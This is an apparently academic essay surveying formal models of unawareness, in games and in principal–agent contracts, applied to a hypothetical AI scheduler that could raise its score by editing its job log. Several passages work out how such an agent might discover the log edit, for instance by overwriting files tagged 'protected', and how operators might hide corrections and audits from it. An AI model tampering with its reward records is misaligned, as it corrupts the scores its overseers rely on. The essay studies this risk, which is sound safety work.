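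Defining unawareness through knowledge has a drawback that awareness sets avoid. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* objects that the Modica–Rustichini definition misclassifies overconfident agents. Suppose a scheduler has considered editing the log and is wrongly certain that the edit would fail. It doesn't know that the edit would fail, because that is false, but it thinks it knows, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know. The definition therefore counts it as unaware of a plan it has considered and dismissed. Schipper defines awareness differently for the lattice: an agent is aware of an event if the event can be described in the states the agent considers possible. In his models the two definitions agree, mainly because an agent that is aware of something but doesn't know it always knows that it doesn't know it. That doesn't hold for the overconfident scheduler, which Schipper's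 definition classifies better.

### Which concept would the designer have to remove?

In the worked example, the scheduler was unaware of q, "an edit to the log would raise the score", because the example treated q as a primitive proposition. If the analyst had instead built that claim from w, r and propositions about writing and scores, a scheduler aware of those parts would also have been aware of the claim. In both models, the analyst chooses which claims are primitive, so the gap in the example results from that choice, just as it would result from the choice of an arbitrary awareness set.

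Safety depends on how the agent itself forms thoughts. A planner that builds plans from separate operations, or a language model that can join any words it knows, can form combinations that its designer never listed. If the scheduler can combine concepts freely, and we count it as aware of whatever it can form, then a scheduler with the concepts "log", "write" and "score" is aware of changing the log to raise the score. The designer would have to remove one of those concepts to exclude the plan.

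Each removal takes away something useful. The scheduler reads the log to learn how long past jobs took, and it needs to write files to hand jobs to machines. The score may be the easiest to give up, if the designer can train the scheduler on some other signal. But a scheduler without the concept of a score can still overwrite the log to free disk space, so removing the score rules out only some of the actions in the class.

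Removing a concept can also damage knowledge that doesn't mention it. In the lattice as Heifetz and colleagues define it, moving to a poorer vocabulary removes only the knowledge that the vocabulary can't express. Schipper reports that Galanis drops this condition to study how far unawareness can limit what an agent knows. Suppose the scheduler knows that a log stops growing only when the disk is full, and uses this rule to detect a full disk. A scheduler without the concept of a log can't use the rule, so it may not learn that the disk is full, even though it has the concept of a disk.

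### What keeps the combination out of view?

With arbitrary awareness sets, the scheduler can keep all three concepts and still miss the plan. But the logic doesn't explain why the plan is missing or how long it will stay missing. Halpern and Pucella (2007) point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that anyone who uses an awareness set in practice must explain where it comes from. Lorini and Song (2022) offer one answer: they compute awareness from the agent's belief base (its stock of beliefs), so a new belief can make the agent aware of something new.

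An agent can implicitly know the answer to a question it has never considered. Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, separates an agent's factual information from its awareness information, meaning the questions it has in mind. In her version of the Watson story, he knows that the stable dog did not bark, but the question of an intruder never occurs to him. If asked, he would answer at once that there had been no intruder, because the dog did not bark. He would learn nothing new about the night from the question, but it would allow him to use information he already had.

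Whether an agent is in this position cannot be inferred from its explicit knowledge. In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) add implicit knowledge to lattice models, where explicit knowledge is again implicit knowledge plus awareness. In the earlier example, suppose the true state is (p, q). The scheduler's information might settle that an edit would work, so that it implicitly considers only (p, q) possible, or leave this open, so that it implicitly considers both (p, q) and (p, ¬q) possible. Its explicit view is (p) in either case. After a remark about the log, the first scheduler might immediately know that the edit would work, while the second would still have to find out.

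Schipper is wary of reading implicit knowledge as a prediction. He compares it to Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it, and argues that becoming aware of something may change an agent's state of mind, so that its new explicit knowledge differs from its old implicit knowledge. The warning is fair but applies less strongly here. Schipper allows that implicit knowledge may be easier to make sense of when the agent has the concepts but has failed to reason with them, and a scheduler that knows w and r separately is much closer to "w and r" than Newton was to relativity.

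Computing limits are a natural explanation for that kind of gap. In Halpern and Pucella's account of algorithmic knowledge, an agent has a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a sentence, and the agent knows the sentence if the answer is "Yes". In one example, an eavesdropper on a network can separate joined messages and decrypt a message if she has the key, but she cannot break codes. To check whether she can obtain a given message, her procedure searches for a series of these steps that produces it.

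Suppose an agent has intercepted a message encrypted twice, and has both keys. If its procedure stops after one decryption, it returns "?". If the procedure may take two steps, it returns "Yes". Only the computing limit differs between the two cases. A scheduler that is unaware of a plan because of such a limit can become aware of it when it gets a faster processor.

Algorithmic knowledge still doesn't capture whether an agent would think of a plan, because the procedure responds to a sentence that someone supplies. The scheduler might quickly confirm that a certain five-command sequence would raise its score, yet might never come up with the sequence itself. Under the formal definition, it knows that the sequence would work. A safety claim needs to cover whether the agent would generate the plan as well as whether it could check it.

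Conversely, an agent can have a plan in view without being able to work out whether it would succeed. Halpern and Pucella describe Alice, who wonders whether a large number is prime but cannot work it out. She has both answers in mind. They represent her uncertainty by having her treat a world for each answer as possible, although one of these is an impossible world because it contradicts arithmetic. Similarly, a scheduler may be fully aware of an edit but unable to work out whether the operators' checks would catch it.

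### Counting plans

Generating plans can take a lot of computation. If the scheduler has 20 basic operations and may use any of them at each step, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, ten-step plans. Each further step multiplies the number by 20. The times below assume that the scheduler examines a million plans per second.

| Steps in the plan | Number of plans | Time to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
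| 2 | 400 | Less than a millisecond |
| 5 | 3.2 million | About 3 seconds |
| 10 | About 10¹³ | About 4 months |
| 11 | About 2 × 10¹⁴ | About 6.5 years |
| 12 | About 4 × 10¹⁵ | About 130 years |

Even if every way of changing the log took twelve steps and the scheduler tried plans in no particular order, the time needed to examine every plan could overstate how long the scheduler stays unaware of the class, because it stops being unaware as soon as it considers one member. If one ten-step plan in a million raised the score by changing the log, there would be about ten million such plans, and a scheduler picking ten-step plans at random would come across one after about a million tries, which would take about one second.

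Guided search needs far less work. If the scheduler rates all 20 operations at each step and pursues only the best two, it makes about 20,000 ratings to build 1,024 ten-step plans. If it recognises a useful halfway point, such as having a copy of the log without the late jobs, it can search for five steps that lead there and five that lead on to a higher score. That means checking 2 × 20⁵ = 6.4 million five-step sequences, which takes about 6 seconds at the same speed.

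Whether guided search finds a log edit depends on how the scheduler rates each step. If it rates steps by how much they seem to help the score, the search leads towards the log, because the log determines the score. If it rates them by how closely they resemble past scheduling work, the search may keep missing the edit. Adding operations can also shorten the search. A single command that edits and replaces a file could reduce a ten-step plan to one step, and the scheduler would then choose among 21 options.

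A gap that depends on search may therefore close if the agent's speed, its guide or its set of operations changes. An upgrade could change all three, even if the designer never teaches the scheduler a new concept.

### Knowing that something is missing

An agent can also know or suspect that it has a gap, which KU introspection allows as long as the agent can't say what is missing. Halpern and Rêgo express that thought by adding quantifiers over sentences to the logic of awareness sets. With K for explicit knowledge and A for awareness, they can write

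K(∃x ¬A x),

which means that the agent knows there is some sentence x it is unaware of. The agent need not be able to state x.

Halpern and Rêgo's original logic could not represent an agent that was unsure whether it had missed anything. The logic used the same language in every state, and agents knew what they were aware of, so an agent had the same awareness set in every state it considered possible. The agent therefore knew whether that set covered the whole language, and so whether anything was missing. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) solves this by letting the language vary from state to state.

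Suppose the scheduler is aware only of sentences about jobs and machines. It considers two states possible. In the first, the language contains only those sentences. In the second, the language also contains sentences about a log. The scheduler's awareness set is the same in both states but complete only in the first, so the scheduler doesn't know whether there are sentences it is unaware of.

In Walker's *Unawareness with "Possible" Possible Worlds* (2011), an agent may also be wrong about whether it is fully aware, which means being aware of a fixed set of sentences. For example, a scheduler could be sure that its list of options was complete while missing every plan that changes the log.

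Other agents can give it a reason to doubt that. *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness* considers an agent that knows another agent is aware of something it is not. If the scheduler found a note that read "nobody tell the scheduler about the shortcut", it would learn that the operators had a plan in mind that it had never considered. Halpern and Rêgo's earlier logic can express this, but it is undecidable, meaning no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is valid. The paper's logic is decidable because it replaces the quantifiers with operators for being aware of everything and for being aware of everything another agent is aware of.

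The suspicion can be quite specific. Halpern and Piermont write C for "is a computer" and Q for "is a quantum computer", and represent their buyer's partial awareness as

K(∃P ∀x (Q(x) ⇔ C(x) ∧ P(x))).

The agent knows that some property P separates quantum computers from the rest. She can also act on a distinction she can't describe. Suppose there are two kinds of quantum computer and she wants only one of them. If she knows that a certain company makes only the other kind, she can use the company's name in place of the missing description and insist on a contract that lets her return any machine made by that company.

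The scheduler could do the same with files. Let C mean "is a file" and Q mean "is a file that affects the midnight number". The scheduler may know that some property separates the Q files from other files without having the concept of a log or a record. If the operators have tagged the Q files "protected", it can use the tag in place of the missing property and plan to "overwrite the files tagged protected". Carrying out that plan would change the log, even though the scheduler still lacks the concept its designer withheld.

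## How do players who are unaware of some moves behave, and does play reveal the moves?

The scheduler shares its data centre with operators, users and other programs, and any of them may do something it has never considered. Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others do. Game theorists normally assume that every player knows all the moves open to everyone, but real players often don't. A company may count on customers not knowing that they can complain, and an army may have a weapon its enemy has never thought of. In a game with unawareness, players may have different and incomplete views of the available moves. Unawareness of a move can change how players act, and their actions can reveal the move to those who were unaware of it.

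### A missing move changes the best choice

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a game between two players, A and B. A moves first. If she moves down, the game ends. If she moves across, B chooses between across and down, and the game ends.

| Moves | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A down | 1 | 1 |
| A across, B across | 0 | 2 |
| A across, B down | 2 | 3 |

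Suppose both players know all this. B would rather move down, which gives him 3, than across, which gives him 2. A expects him to move down, so she moves across and gets 2 instead of 1. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Now suppose A doesn't know that B can move down. She thinks B can only move across, which would leave her with 0, so she moves down and takes 1. B also gets 1, although he could have had 3. A's reasoning is correct for the game she has in mind, but that game leaves out one of B's moves.

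Ordinary Nash equilibrium can't describe this situation. It requires that each player would keep her strategy even if she knew the others' strategies, but B's strategy is to move down if he gets the chance, and A can't know that while she is unaware of the move. Rêgo and Halpern (2007) describe another difficulty in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. Game theorists sometimes think of a strategy as a program that a player writes at the start to play for her. A player who may become aware of new moves can't write a program for the whole game, because it would need instructions for moves she hasn't thought of.

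### One game for each point of view

Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with a collection of augmented games. An augmented game is an ordinary game tree that also lists, at each point where a player moves, the histories (sequences of moves) that the player is aware of. One augmented game describes the game as the modeller, an all-knowing observer, sees it, and includes every player and every move. The others describe the game as a player sees it, or as one player thinks another sees it.

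A function F connects these games. At each point where a player moves in an augmented game, F specifies the game she believes she is playing and the points in that game where she thinks she may be. A game with awareness is a triple (G, Γᵐ, F), where G is the collection of augmented games and Γᵐ is the modeller's game.

In the example, Γᵐ is the full game. The collection also contains a short game without B's move down. When A makes her opening move in the full game, F gives the short game, because that is the one she has in mind. If she moves across, B moves next, and F gives the full game.

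Halpern and Rêgo impose conditions to keep these views consistent. The game a player has in mind contains exactly the histories she is aware of. In the basic model, she can't think that someone else is aware of a history she is unaware of. Players don't forget histories, and a player's view of the game changes only when she becomes aware of more moves.

The model can also represent a player who is unsure what another player is aware of. Suppose A and B both know every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B is unaware of down. In her view of the game, chance moves first and makes B unaware with probability p. An unaware B would move across and leave her with 0, while an aware B would move down and give her 2. Moving across is therefore worth

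p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2(1 − p),

compared with 1 for moving down. A should move across if p is below one half, and down if it is above. At p = 0.6, moving across is worth only 0.8, so she moves down and both players get 1, even though both know every move. A mistaken belief that someone is unaware can do as much damage as real unawareness.

### Generalized Nash equilibrium

A local strategy describes how a player acts while she believes that a particular game is the real one. A generalized Nash equilibrium has one local strategy for every pair (i, Γ′), where Γ′ is a game that player i takes to be real at some point. Each local strategy must be a best reply, within its own game, to the other local strategies. If σ is the whole set of local strategies and EU is expected payoff, then

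EU of σ for i in Γ′ ≥ EU for i in Γ′ after any change to i's local strategy for Γ′ alone.

When A is unaware of B's move down, the following local strategies form an equilibrium:

| Player | Game the player has in mind | Local strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Short game | Down, for 1 instead of 0 |
| B | Short game | Across, his only move |
| B | Full game | Down, for 3 instead of 2 |

A needs no local strategy for the full game because she never considers it. The second row describes B as A imagines him, and the third describes the real B.

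This definition treats a player as a separate agent for each game she might believe she is playing. Halpern and Rêgo argue that this is appropriate because a player who doesn't suspect that her view of the game is incomplete can't prepare for it to change. If she later becomes aware of more moves, she can't change the moves she has already made.

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has at least one generalized Nash equilibrium. Their proof combines the collection of games into one ordinary game. Chance first picks a game from the collection, giving each a positive probability. Each pair (i, Γ′) of a player and a game becomes a separate player, who receives i's usual payoff if chance picks Γ′ and 0 otherwise. Halpern and Rêgo show that this combined game has a Nash equilibrium, and that its Nash equilibria correspond one for one to the generalized equilibria of the original.

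Some of these equilibria are unreasonable. In the game where A is unsure what B is aware of, there is another equilibrium for every value of p, in which even an aware B plans to move across and A therefore moves down. B's plan doesn't affect his payoff because he never gets to move. But if A did move across, an aware B would do better to move down, so his plan is not credible. Rêgo and Halpern exclude such plans by extending sequential equilibrium, which requires a best reply at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. They prove that an equilibrium of this stricter kind also always exists.

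Players' awareness can change during a game in this model. For example, investors may learn of a strategy by watching someone else use it. Rêgo and Halpern include such changes in the description of the game, so the modeller has to specify when they happen. The equilibrium then describes what players do given those changes, but not how they would play the next time.

### Moves a player can't describe

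So far, A hasn't suspected that any moves are missing. Halpern and Rêgo represent such a suspicion with a virtual move, which stands for something a player might do that the person imagining it can't describe. A can't work out what would follow a virtual move by B, so she assigns it the payoffs she expects. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program, which searches a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position.

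Suppose A adds a virtual move for B to the short game, and guesses that it would give her 1.5 and B 2.5. She expects B to prefer it to across, which gives him 2, so she moves across. B then moves down, and they get 2 and 3. A has made the same move she would have made if she had known about down. If she had guessed that the virtual move would give B only 1, she would have expected him to ignore it, and would have moved down. She could also be wrong that B has another move. Games with virtual moves always have a generalized Nash equilibrium too.

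An opponent's surprising move can give a player reason to be suspicious. Suppose B is unaware of down, but A thinks he probably knows about it and moves across. As B sees the game, moving across can only earn A 0, when she could have had 1. In an ordinary game, B would have to conclude that A had made a mistake. Rêgo and Halpern point out that in a game with awareness, a player in B's position may instead realize that he is unaware of something and change his strategy.

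A player can also imagine a virtual move of her own. She might delay a decision because she expects to learn of more options, or she might look for them. A scheduler has such a virtual move if it suspects there is another way to raise its score. If it thinks the unknown option could be worth more than the 80 it gets for honest work, it has a reason to search, even though it has never thought of editing the log.

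### When play exposes the move

Economists often interpret an equilibrium as settled behaviour, in which players have learned what others do and have no reason to change. Schipper (2017), in *Self-Confirming Games*, argues that this interpretation can fail when players are unaware of some moves, because play may reveal those moves.

In his first example, player 1 can either do a job herself or delegate it to player 2. If she delegates, player 2 chooses among three actions, but player 1 is aware of only two of them. She delegates because either of those two would give her a higher payoff than doing the job herself. Player 2 then takes the third action, which gives him 10, more than he would get from either of the others, and gives her 0.

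Player 1 has now seen the third action. In the next round she knows what delegating would lead to, so she does the job herself. Both players acted rationally in the first round, but they can't settle into that behaviour, because it destroys the view of the game that made delegating rational for player 1. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying".

This doesn't contradict Halpern and Rêgo's existence result. The delegation game has a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 delegates and player 2 takes the third action, and that equilibrium correctly predicts the first round. Generalized Nash equilibrium suits a single encounter, while Schipper asks what players would still be doing after many rounds.

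For that purpose he uses self-confirming equilibrium, which in ordinary games is weaker than Nash equilibrium. Players must act rationally at every point that play actually reaches, and nothing they observe may contradict their beliefs about each other. But they can be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. For games with unawareness, Schipper also requires that each player's awareness stay the same throughout play. The delegation game has no self-confirming equilibrium, because the only rational way to play it makes player 1 aware of something new. So a game with unawareness can lack even this weak kind of steady state.

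### The discovery process

Schipper follows players from game to game because one round can change the game they have in mind for the next. A fuller version of the work, *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds possibilities she had not conceived of before.

After each round, a player's new picture of the game combines everything she was aware of at any point in the round. The players start the next round with these new pictures, and Schipper calls the resulting game the discovered version. It has the same players, physical moves and payoffs as the previous game. A discovery process consists of these games, the rule that leads from each game to its discovered version, and a description of how players act in each one. A game is self-confirming if nobody discovers anything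 when the players act as the process specifies. The process stops there because the players face the same game again.

Every discovery process reaches a self-confirming game. Players never lose awareness, so the process can't return to an earlier game. There are only finitely many possible games, so it must eventually stop. In the delegation example, it stops after one discovery.

Schipper's existence theorem covers players who act rationally in each round and reason as far as they can about each other's rationality. For every finite game with unawareness, there is a discovery process in which such players reach a self-confirming game. That game has a self-confirming equilibrium in which players use only strategies that survive this reasoning. Rational players can therefore reach a steady state, though possibly in a different game from the one they started with. Discoveries stop at that point,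 but the players may still be unaware of some moves.

The result depends on the assumption that players maximise their payoff in the current round and never accept a loss now to discover something useful later. Schipper defends a version of this assumption on the grounds that players could only choose an optimal strategy for discovery if they already knew everything there is to discover. That is right for a player who suspects nothing, but a player with a virtual move could still experiment without knowing what she would find. A steady state is therefore less secure if players suspect that something is missing.

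Schipper's model also makes discovery easier than it may be in practice. At the end of a round, every outcome that a player considers possible must give her the payoff she received. If none of the outcomes she was already aware of fits that payoff, she must have become aware of one that does. Suppose an operator alters the log and the scheduler scores 100 on a day when it knows that a fifth of its jobs were late. In the model, the scheduler would have to become aware of some course of events that explains the score. A real scheduler might conclude only that something had affected the score.

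Players in the model also understand the possible payoffs of a move as soon as they discover it. Schipper acknowledges that this can be unrealistic, since Röntgen did not immediately realise that the X-rays he had discovered were harmful. A scheduler might likewise discover that someone can edit the log but not immediately realise how an edit would affect its score.

### Unawareness that lasts

Schipper's second example, in the 2021 version, shows how unawareness can last among rational players. Here player 1 is the employer and player 2 is the worker. As before, the worker has an action, m, that the employer is unaware of. The employer now also has an action, z, that the worker is unaware of. She can take z only if he first takes another action, ℓ. Both do best when she delegates, he takes ℓ and she then takes z.

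In the first round, the employer delegates. The worker doesn't know about z and thinks m is better than ℓ, so he takes m. The employer discovers m and does the job herself from then on. Because the worker never takes ℓ, she never has a chance to take z, and he never finds out about it. She would like to tell him, since both would gain, but she has no way to communicate in the game.

If the worker had taken ℓ by mistake in the first round, the employer would have taken z and the worker would have discovered it. He would then have had no reason to take m, so the employer would have remained unaware of m instead.

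| What has happened so far | Employer is unaware of | Worker is unaware of | What rational players do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | m | z | Employer delegates, worker takes m |
| Worker took m | Nothing | z | Employer does the job herself in every round |
| Worker took ℓ by mistake, employer took z | m | Nothing | Employer delegates, worker takes ℓ, employer takes z, in every round |
| Both m and z have occurred | Nothing | Nothing | Employer delegates, worker takes ℓ, employer takes z, in every round |

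The last three rows are all steady states if players act rationally once they reach them, though a further mistake could move the players from the second or third row to the fourth. In the third row, the employer stays unaware of m because the worker has a better option, not because m is hard to understand. She would discover m the first time he took it.

What players discover depends only on the moves actually made. Schipper shows that if two sets of strategies produce the same sequence of moves, they also lead to the same discovered version of the game, even if they differ in what players would have done in other circumstances. So a worker who would take m under slightly different conditions reveals nothing about it until those conditions arise.

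Tada (2022) finds a similar steady state in games where players move at the same time and discover actions as they play. Players who choose the best reply to the previous round end up within a set of actions closed under rational behaviour. This means, roughly, that when everyone expects the others to stay within the set, each player's best replies are in it too. Once play settles there, players may never discover the actions outside the set that they are still unaware of.

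The scheduler's unawareness could last in the same way. If nobody ever alters the log, the scheduler sees no evidence there that finishing times can change after a job ends, and it might run for years without considering an edit. Suppose an operator then corrects a mistyped finishing time that the scheduler has already read, and the midnight score goes up. The scheduler now has evidence that someone can change the log and that a change can raise its score, even though the designer hasn't changed its planning model or its permissions.

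How long this takes depends on how many people and programs can write to the log and how often each makes an edit that the scheduler notices. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of making such an edit, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such edit in a year is then about 31 percent with one person or program and about 84 percent with five.

These people and programs also have their own reasons to reveal or hide the move. Operators who know the scheduler is unaware may avoid correcting the log where it can see them, much as one party to a contract may avoid mentioning something the other has overlooked. A user whose job finished late may not care about hiding the move. Another program that shares the scheduler's score would gain if the scheduler learned to edit the log, just as the employer would gain if the worker learned about z.

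Schipper's model has the same players in every round, which helps to maintain a steady state. He avoids populations whose members meet at random because each player would then have to keep track of what the others were aware of. A data centre, by contrast, takes on new staff and installs new software, and a newcomer may do something that nobody has done before. If the scheduler observes the new action, it remains aware of it after the newcomer leaves. The operators could restore a copy of the scheduler saved before the observation, but they would first have to realise that it had seen something new.

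## When does a principal gain by keeping an agent unaware?

Operators who avoid correcting the log where the scheduler can see them are deliberately keeping the scheduler unaware. Economists have asked when such silence benefits the person who keeps it, mostly in employment. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as an employee, and the two want different things. *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012), the closest formal study, considers an agent who doesn't realise that he can choose how hard to work.

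In the ordinary version of the problem, the agent knows he can choose how much effort to make, and the principal sees only the results of his work. A flat wage gives him no reason to make an effort. Paying him by results does, but it makes his pay depend partly on luck. Because he dislikes risk, she has to pay him more on average to make up for it.

The principal's contract has to satisfy two conditions. The participation constraint requires the agent to expect at least as much utility from the job as he could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires the effort she wants to be the effort he would choose, given how she pays him. The incentive constraint is the reason she has to pay him extra for bearing risk.

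### The default action

An unaware agent doesn't choose his effort, so the incentive constraint doesn't apply to him. He puts in a default level of effort, which von Thadden and Zhao call τ. It comes from habit, training or upbringing and doesn't respond to pay. One of their examples is an employee who keeps her tools in good condition without reward because she was brought up that way.

They offer two readings of the agent's unawareness. He may never have thought of the activity, or he may know of it without knowing what it leads to. The second reading fits a scheduler that can write to files but doesn't know that its score comes from one of them.

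The principal can offer a complete contract, which names the effort she wants, or an incomplete one, which states only the pay. The two are equivalent for an aware agent, but the complete contract reveals to an unaware agent that he can choose his effort.

Suppose she stays silent. She can then pay a flat wage just high enough to make the agent accept the job. If his utility is V(w) − C(a), where w is his wage and a his effort, and he could get a utility of u elsewhere, her profit is

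E[x | τ] − V⁻¹(u + C(τ)),

where E[x | τ] is the expected output at the default effort and V⁻¹(u + C(τ)) is the flat wage. This profit is highest when τ equals the effort that she would demand if she could observe it, known as the first-best effort. It falls as τ moves away in either direction. Her profit from naming the choice doesn't depend on τ, and it is always below the first-best profit because of the extra pay for risk. So there is a range of defaults around the first-best effort for which she does better to say nothing, and outside that range she does better to name the choice.

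In one numerical example, the principal does better by staying silent if the agent's default effort is between 0.18 and 0.64. Above that range, the agent works too hard for silence to be the better choice. Work is a burden to him even when he hasn't chosen to do it, and the principal has to pay him enough to make up for it.

Von Thadden and Zhao suggest that this is why many firms don't spell out their sick-leave policy. If employees take roughly the right amount of leave anyway, detailed rules and monitoring may cost more than they save.

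### An illustration with numbers

The following example does not come from von Thadden and Zhao. An agent's utility is the square root of his wage, minus 1 if he works hard. He could get a utility of 1 elsewhere. His project succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.4 if he doesn't.

Suppose the agent is unaware that he could slack off and works hard by default. He accepts a flat wage w if √w − 1 is at least 1, so the principal has to pay him 4.

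An aware agent would accept the 4 and slack off. To make him work hard, the principal has to pay him more for success than for failure. Let s be the square root of his wage after a success and f the square root of his wage after a failure.

1. He prefers hard work if 0.8s + 0.2f − 1 ≥ 0.4s + 0.6f, which means that s − f must be at least 2.5.
2. He accepts the job if 0.8s + 0.2f − 1 ≥ 1.
3. The cheapest way to satisfy both conditions is f = 0 and s = 2.5, which means a wage of 6.25 after a success and nothing after a failure.
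4. The expected wage is 0.8 × 6.25 = 5.

The aware agent does the same work as the unaware one but costs 1 more, which is the price of the risk he bears.

Keeping the agent unaware is attractive here only because his default action is good. If he slacked off by default, he would still accept a flat wage of 1 while unaware. Let X be the value of a success. The principal would then earn 0.4X − 1 by staying silent and 0.8X − 5 by telling him about the choice and paying for results, so telling him would be better whenever X was above 10.

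### When some agents already know

Suppose that unaware agents work hard by default, but a share q of agents are aware and would slack off under a flat wage. The principal can't tell which agents are aware, so she has to offer everyone the same pay. Her average profit is 0.8X − 4 − 0.4qX with the flat wage and 0.8X − 5 with the incentive wage. The flat wage is better only if q is below 2.5/X.

| Value of a success (X) | Profit from an unaware agent on the flat wage | Profit from an aware agent on the flat wage | Profit from any agent on the incentive wage | The flat wage is better if the aware share is below |
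|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 156 | 76 | 155 | 1.25% |
| 2,000 | 1,596 | 796 | 1,595 | 0.125% |

Relying on unawareness saves the principal 1 per agent regardless of the stakes, but she loses 0.4X in output for each aware agent, and that loss grows with the stakes. If she has only one agent, q is the probability that he is aware. To gain from relying on his unawareness, she needs to be at least 87.5 percent sure of it at X = 20 and 99.875 percent sure at X = 2,000.

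A long-running agent soon reaches these limits. At the earlier rate of 1 in 100,000 per job, with 1,000 jobs a day, the chance that the idea of editing the log has arisen reaches 12.5 percent after about 13 days. It reaches 0.125 percent after 125 jobs, or about three hours.

Above the threshold, the principal in this example should pay the incentive wage instead of relying on the agent's unawareness. She doesn't have to make the agent aware by explaining why, because an unaware agent also works hard under that wage.

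Von Thadden and Zhao prove a more general result for a principal who can offer a choice of contracts, none of which mentions effort, and hope that aware and unaware agents pick different ones. For any default at which she would keep a single unaware agent unaware, there is a threshold share of aware agents below which she leaves the unaware agents unaware and above which she makes everyone aware. If the default is exactly the effort she would buy from an aware agent, as in the illustration, she never gains by naming the choice. Otherwise, as long as her contract for aware agents gives them no more than they could get elsewhere, she gains by naming the choice once nearly everyone is aware.

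Before the threshold, the principal also adjusts the unaware agents' contract. In the version with two possible outcomes, she ties their pay slightly to results as soon as any agents are aware, and more strongly as the share of aware agents rises. This makes the contract less attractive to an aware agent who wants to slack off.

Principals keep agents unaware when most of them already are, and inform the rest when most are aware, so the pattern reinforces itself. Von Thadden and Zhao suggest that finance passed a tipping point in the late 1980s and 1990s, when firms moved widely to performance pay. In the illustration, an aware agent has no wish to inform his colleagues, because he gets a utility of 2 from slacking off on the flat wage and would get only 1 from the incentive wage.

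### An agent who asks why

So far the unaware agent has considered only whether the offer is good for him. A more careful agent might also ask why the principal is making it. *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (Chen and Zhao, 2013) models an agent who is unaware of some of the principal's actions as well as some of his own. He takes for granted that the principal, like him, will follow the default in any matter he hasn't thought of.

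In their example, a university is hiring a professor. An ordinary contract includes campus housing and is worth 1 to each side. The university can also tell him about a special contract, which appears to be worth 2 to him and nothing to the university. He doesn't realise that the special contract lets the university withdraw the housing. If it does, it gets 2 and he gets nothing. He could get 1 elsewhere.

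A naive professor signs, because 2 is more than 1. Chen and Zhao then consider a professor who accepts only justifiable contracts. A contract is justifiable if, as far as he can see, the university could not have done better with another offer he would have accepted. The special contract fails this test because the university appears to be giving up the 1 it would get from the ordinary contract. He concludes that he is missing something, expects the worst and turns the offer down.

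The university might also have made a mistake. A professor who allows for this gives a probability ρ to the offer being a trap and 1 − ρ to its being an error in his favour. He accepts if

ρ × 0 + (1 − ρ) × 2 ≥ 1,

so he signs when ρ is at most one half. Chen and Zhao call a contract trap-filtered if it is justifiable or if it passes a test of this kind. An agent with ρ = 0 behaves like the naive professor, and an agent with ρ = 1 accepts only justifiable contracts. Traps therefore work best where people rarely expect them.

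The professor can also investigate before he signs. Suppose he chooses the probability c of finding an existing trap, and searching lowers his payoff by c²/2. His best choice is c = ρ, so he looks harder when a trap is more likely. Because he can still walk away if he finds something, he is now willing to consider the offer for any ρ up to about 0.59. But the university risks losing him. If it would get −1 without him, it gains from setting the trap only when ρ is at most one third.

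Chen and Zhao claim that a principal never does better when the agent can investigate than when he can't. They argue that investigation makes him more likely to reject each contract, but in their own example it can make him more likely to sign one. At ρ = 0.55, a professor who can't investigate always rejects the special contract, while one who can investigate misses the trap 45 percent of the time and then signs, because he trusts his own checking. If withdrawing the housing were worth 10 to the university instead of 2, the university would gain from his ability to investigate.

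Whether the principal can keep the agent unaware despite such questions depends on how the offer looks to the agent, given his limited awareness. In von Thadden and Zhao's model, the flat wage raises no suspicion, because the unaware agent thinks of his effort as a fixed part of the job, and a flat wage is the cheapest way to hire someone for a fixed job. The incentive wage in the illustration would look strange to him, and he might wonder what the bonus is for, since the principal is paying 5 on average when 4 would be enough.

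An extension of the model allows for this. If an offer puzzles unaware agents, each works out what is missing with probability δ, which raises the aware share from λ to λ + (1 − λ)δ. With 5 percent of agents aware at the start and δ = 0.1, the share rises to 14.5 percent, which is too high for the flat wage to work at X = 20.

Safeguards could puzzle the scheduler in the same way. Suppose the operators compare the log with a backup every night and the scheduler can see them do it. The comparison would have no purpose if nobody ever changed logs, so a scheduler that looks for one may think of editing the log. The operators can avoid this by running the comparison where the scheduler can't observe it.

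### Hiding events instead of actions

An agent who knows all his own actions may still be unaware of things that could happen. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) describes a manager who has never considered that a product might harm customers and force a recall. The firm's owner has considered it and has to decide whether to mention it in the manager's contract.

If the principal doesn't mention a possible recall, she can write the contract so that the agent gets the minimum payment after one. He doesn't consider that possibility when he decides whether to accept, so she can hire him for less. This is the participation effect. If she does mention the recall, she can use it to judge his work, because a recall is less likely when he is careful. She can then motivate him more cheaply, which is the incentive effect.

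Suppose the contract would pay the manager 100 on average if a recall were impossible, and the chance of a recall is 2 percent when he is careful. Hiding the possibility of a recall saves the owner 0.02 × 100 = 2. She should mention it if that would cut the cost of motivating him by more than 2. The best events to reveal are therefore unlikely when the agent works hard and much more likely when he doesn't. If the owner could observe his effort directly, she would reveal nothing.

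In von Thadden and Zhao's model, telling the agent that he can choose his effort makes him more willing to accept the job, because he can adjust his effort to suit himself, but it also adds an incentive constraint. Revealing an event has the opposite effects in Auster's model. The agent sees a new way to lose money, so he is less willing to accept the job, but the principal gets a better measure of his effort.

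Telling the scheduler that the operators audit the log can have both effects. An audit can deter only an agent that knows about it, so the operators have a reason to announce it. But an unaware scheduler would also learn from the announcement that the log might be wrong and that someone might have changed it. If the scheduler is already aware that it could edit the log, only the deterrent effect matters.

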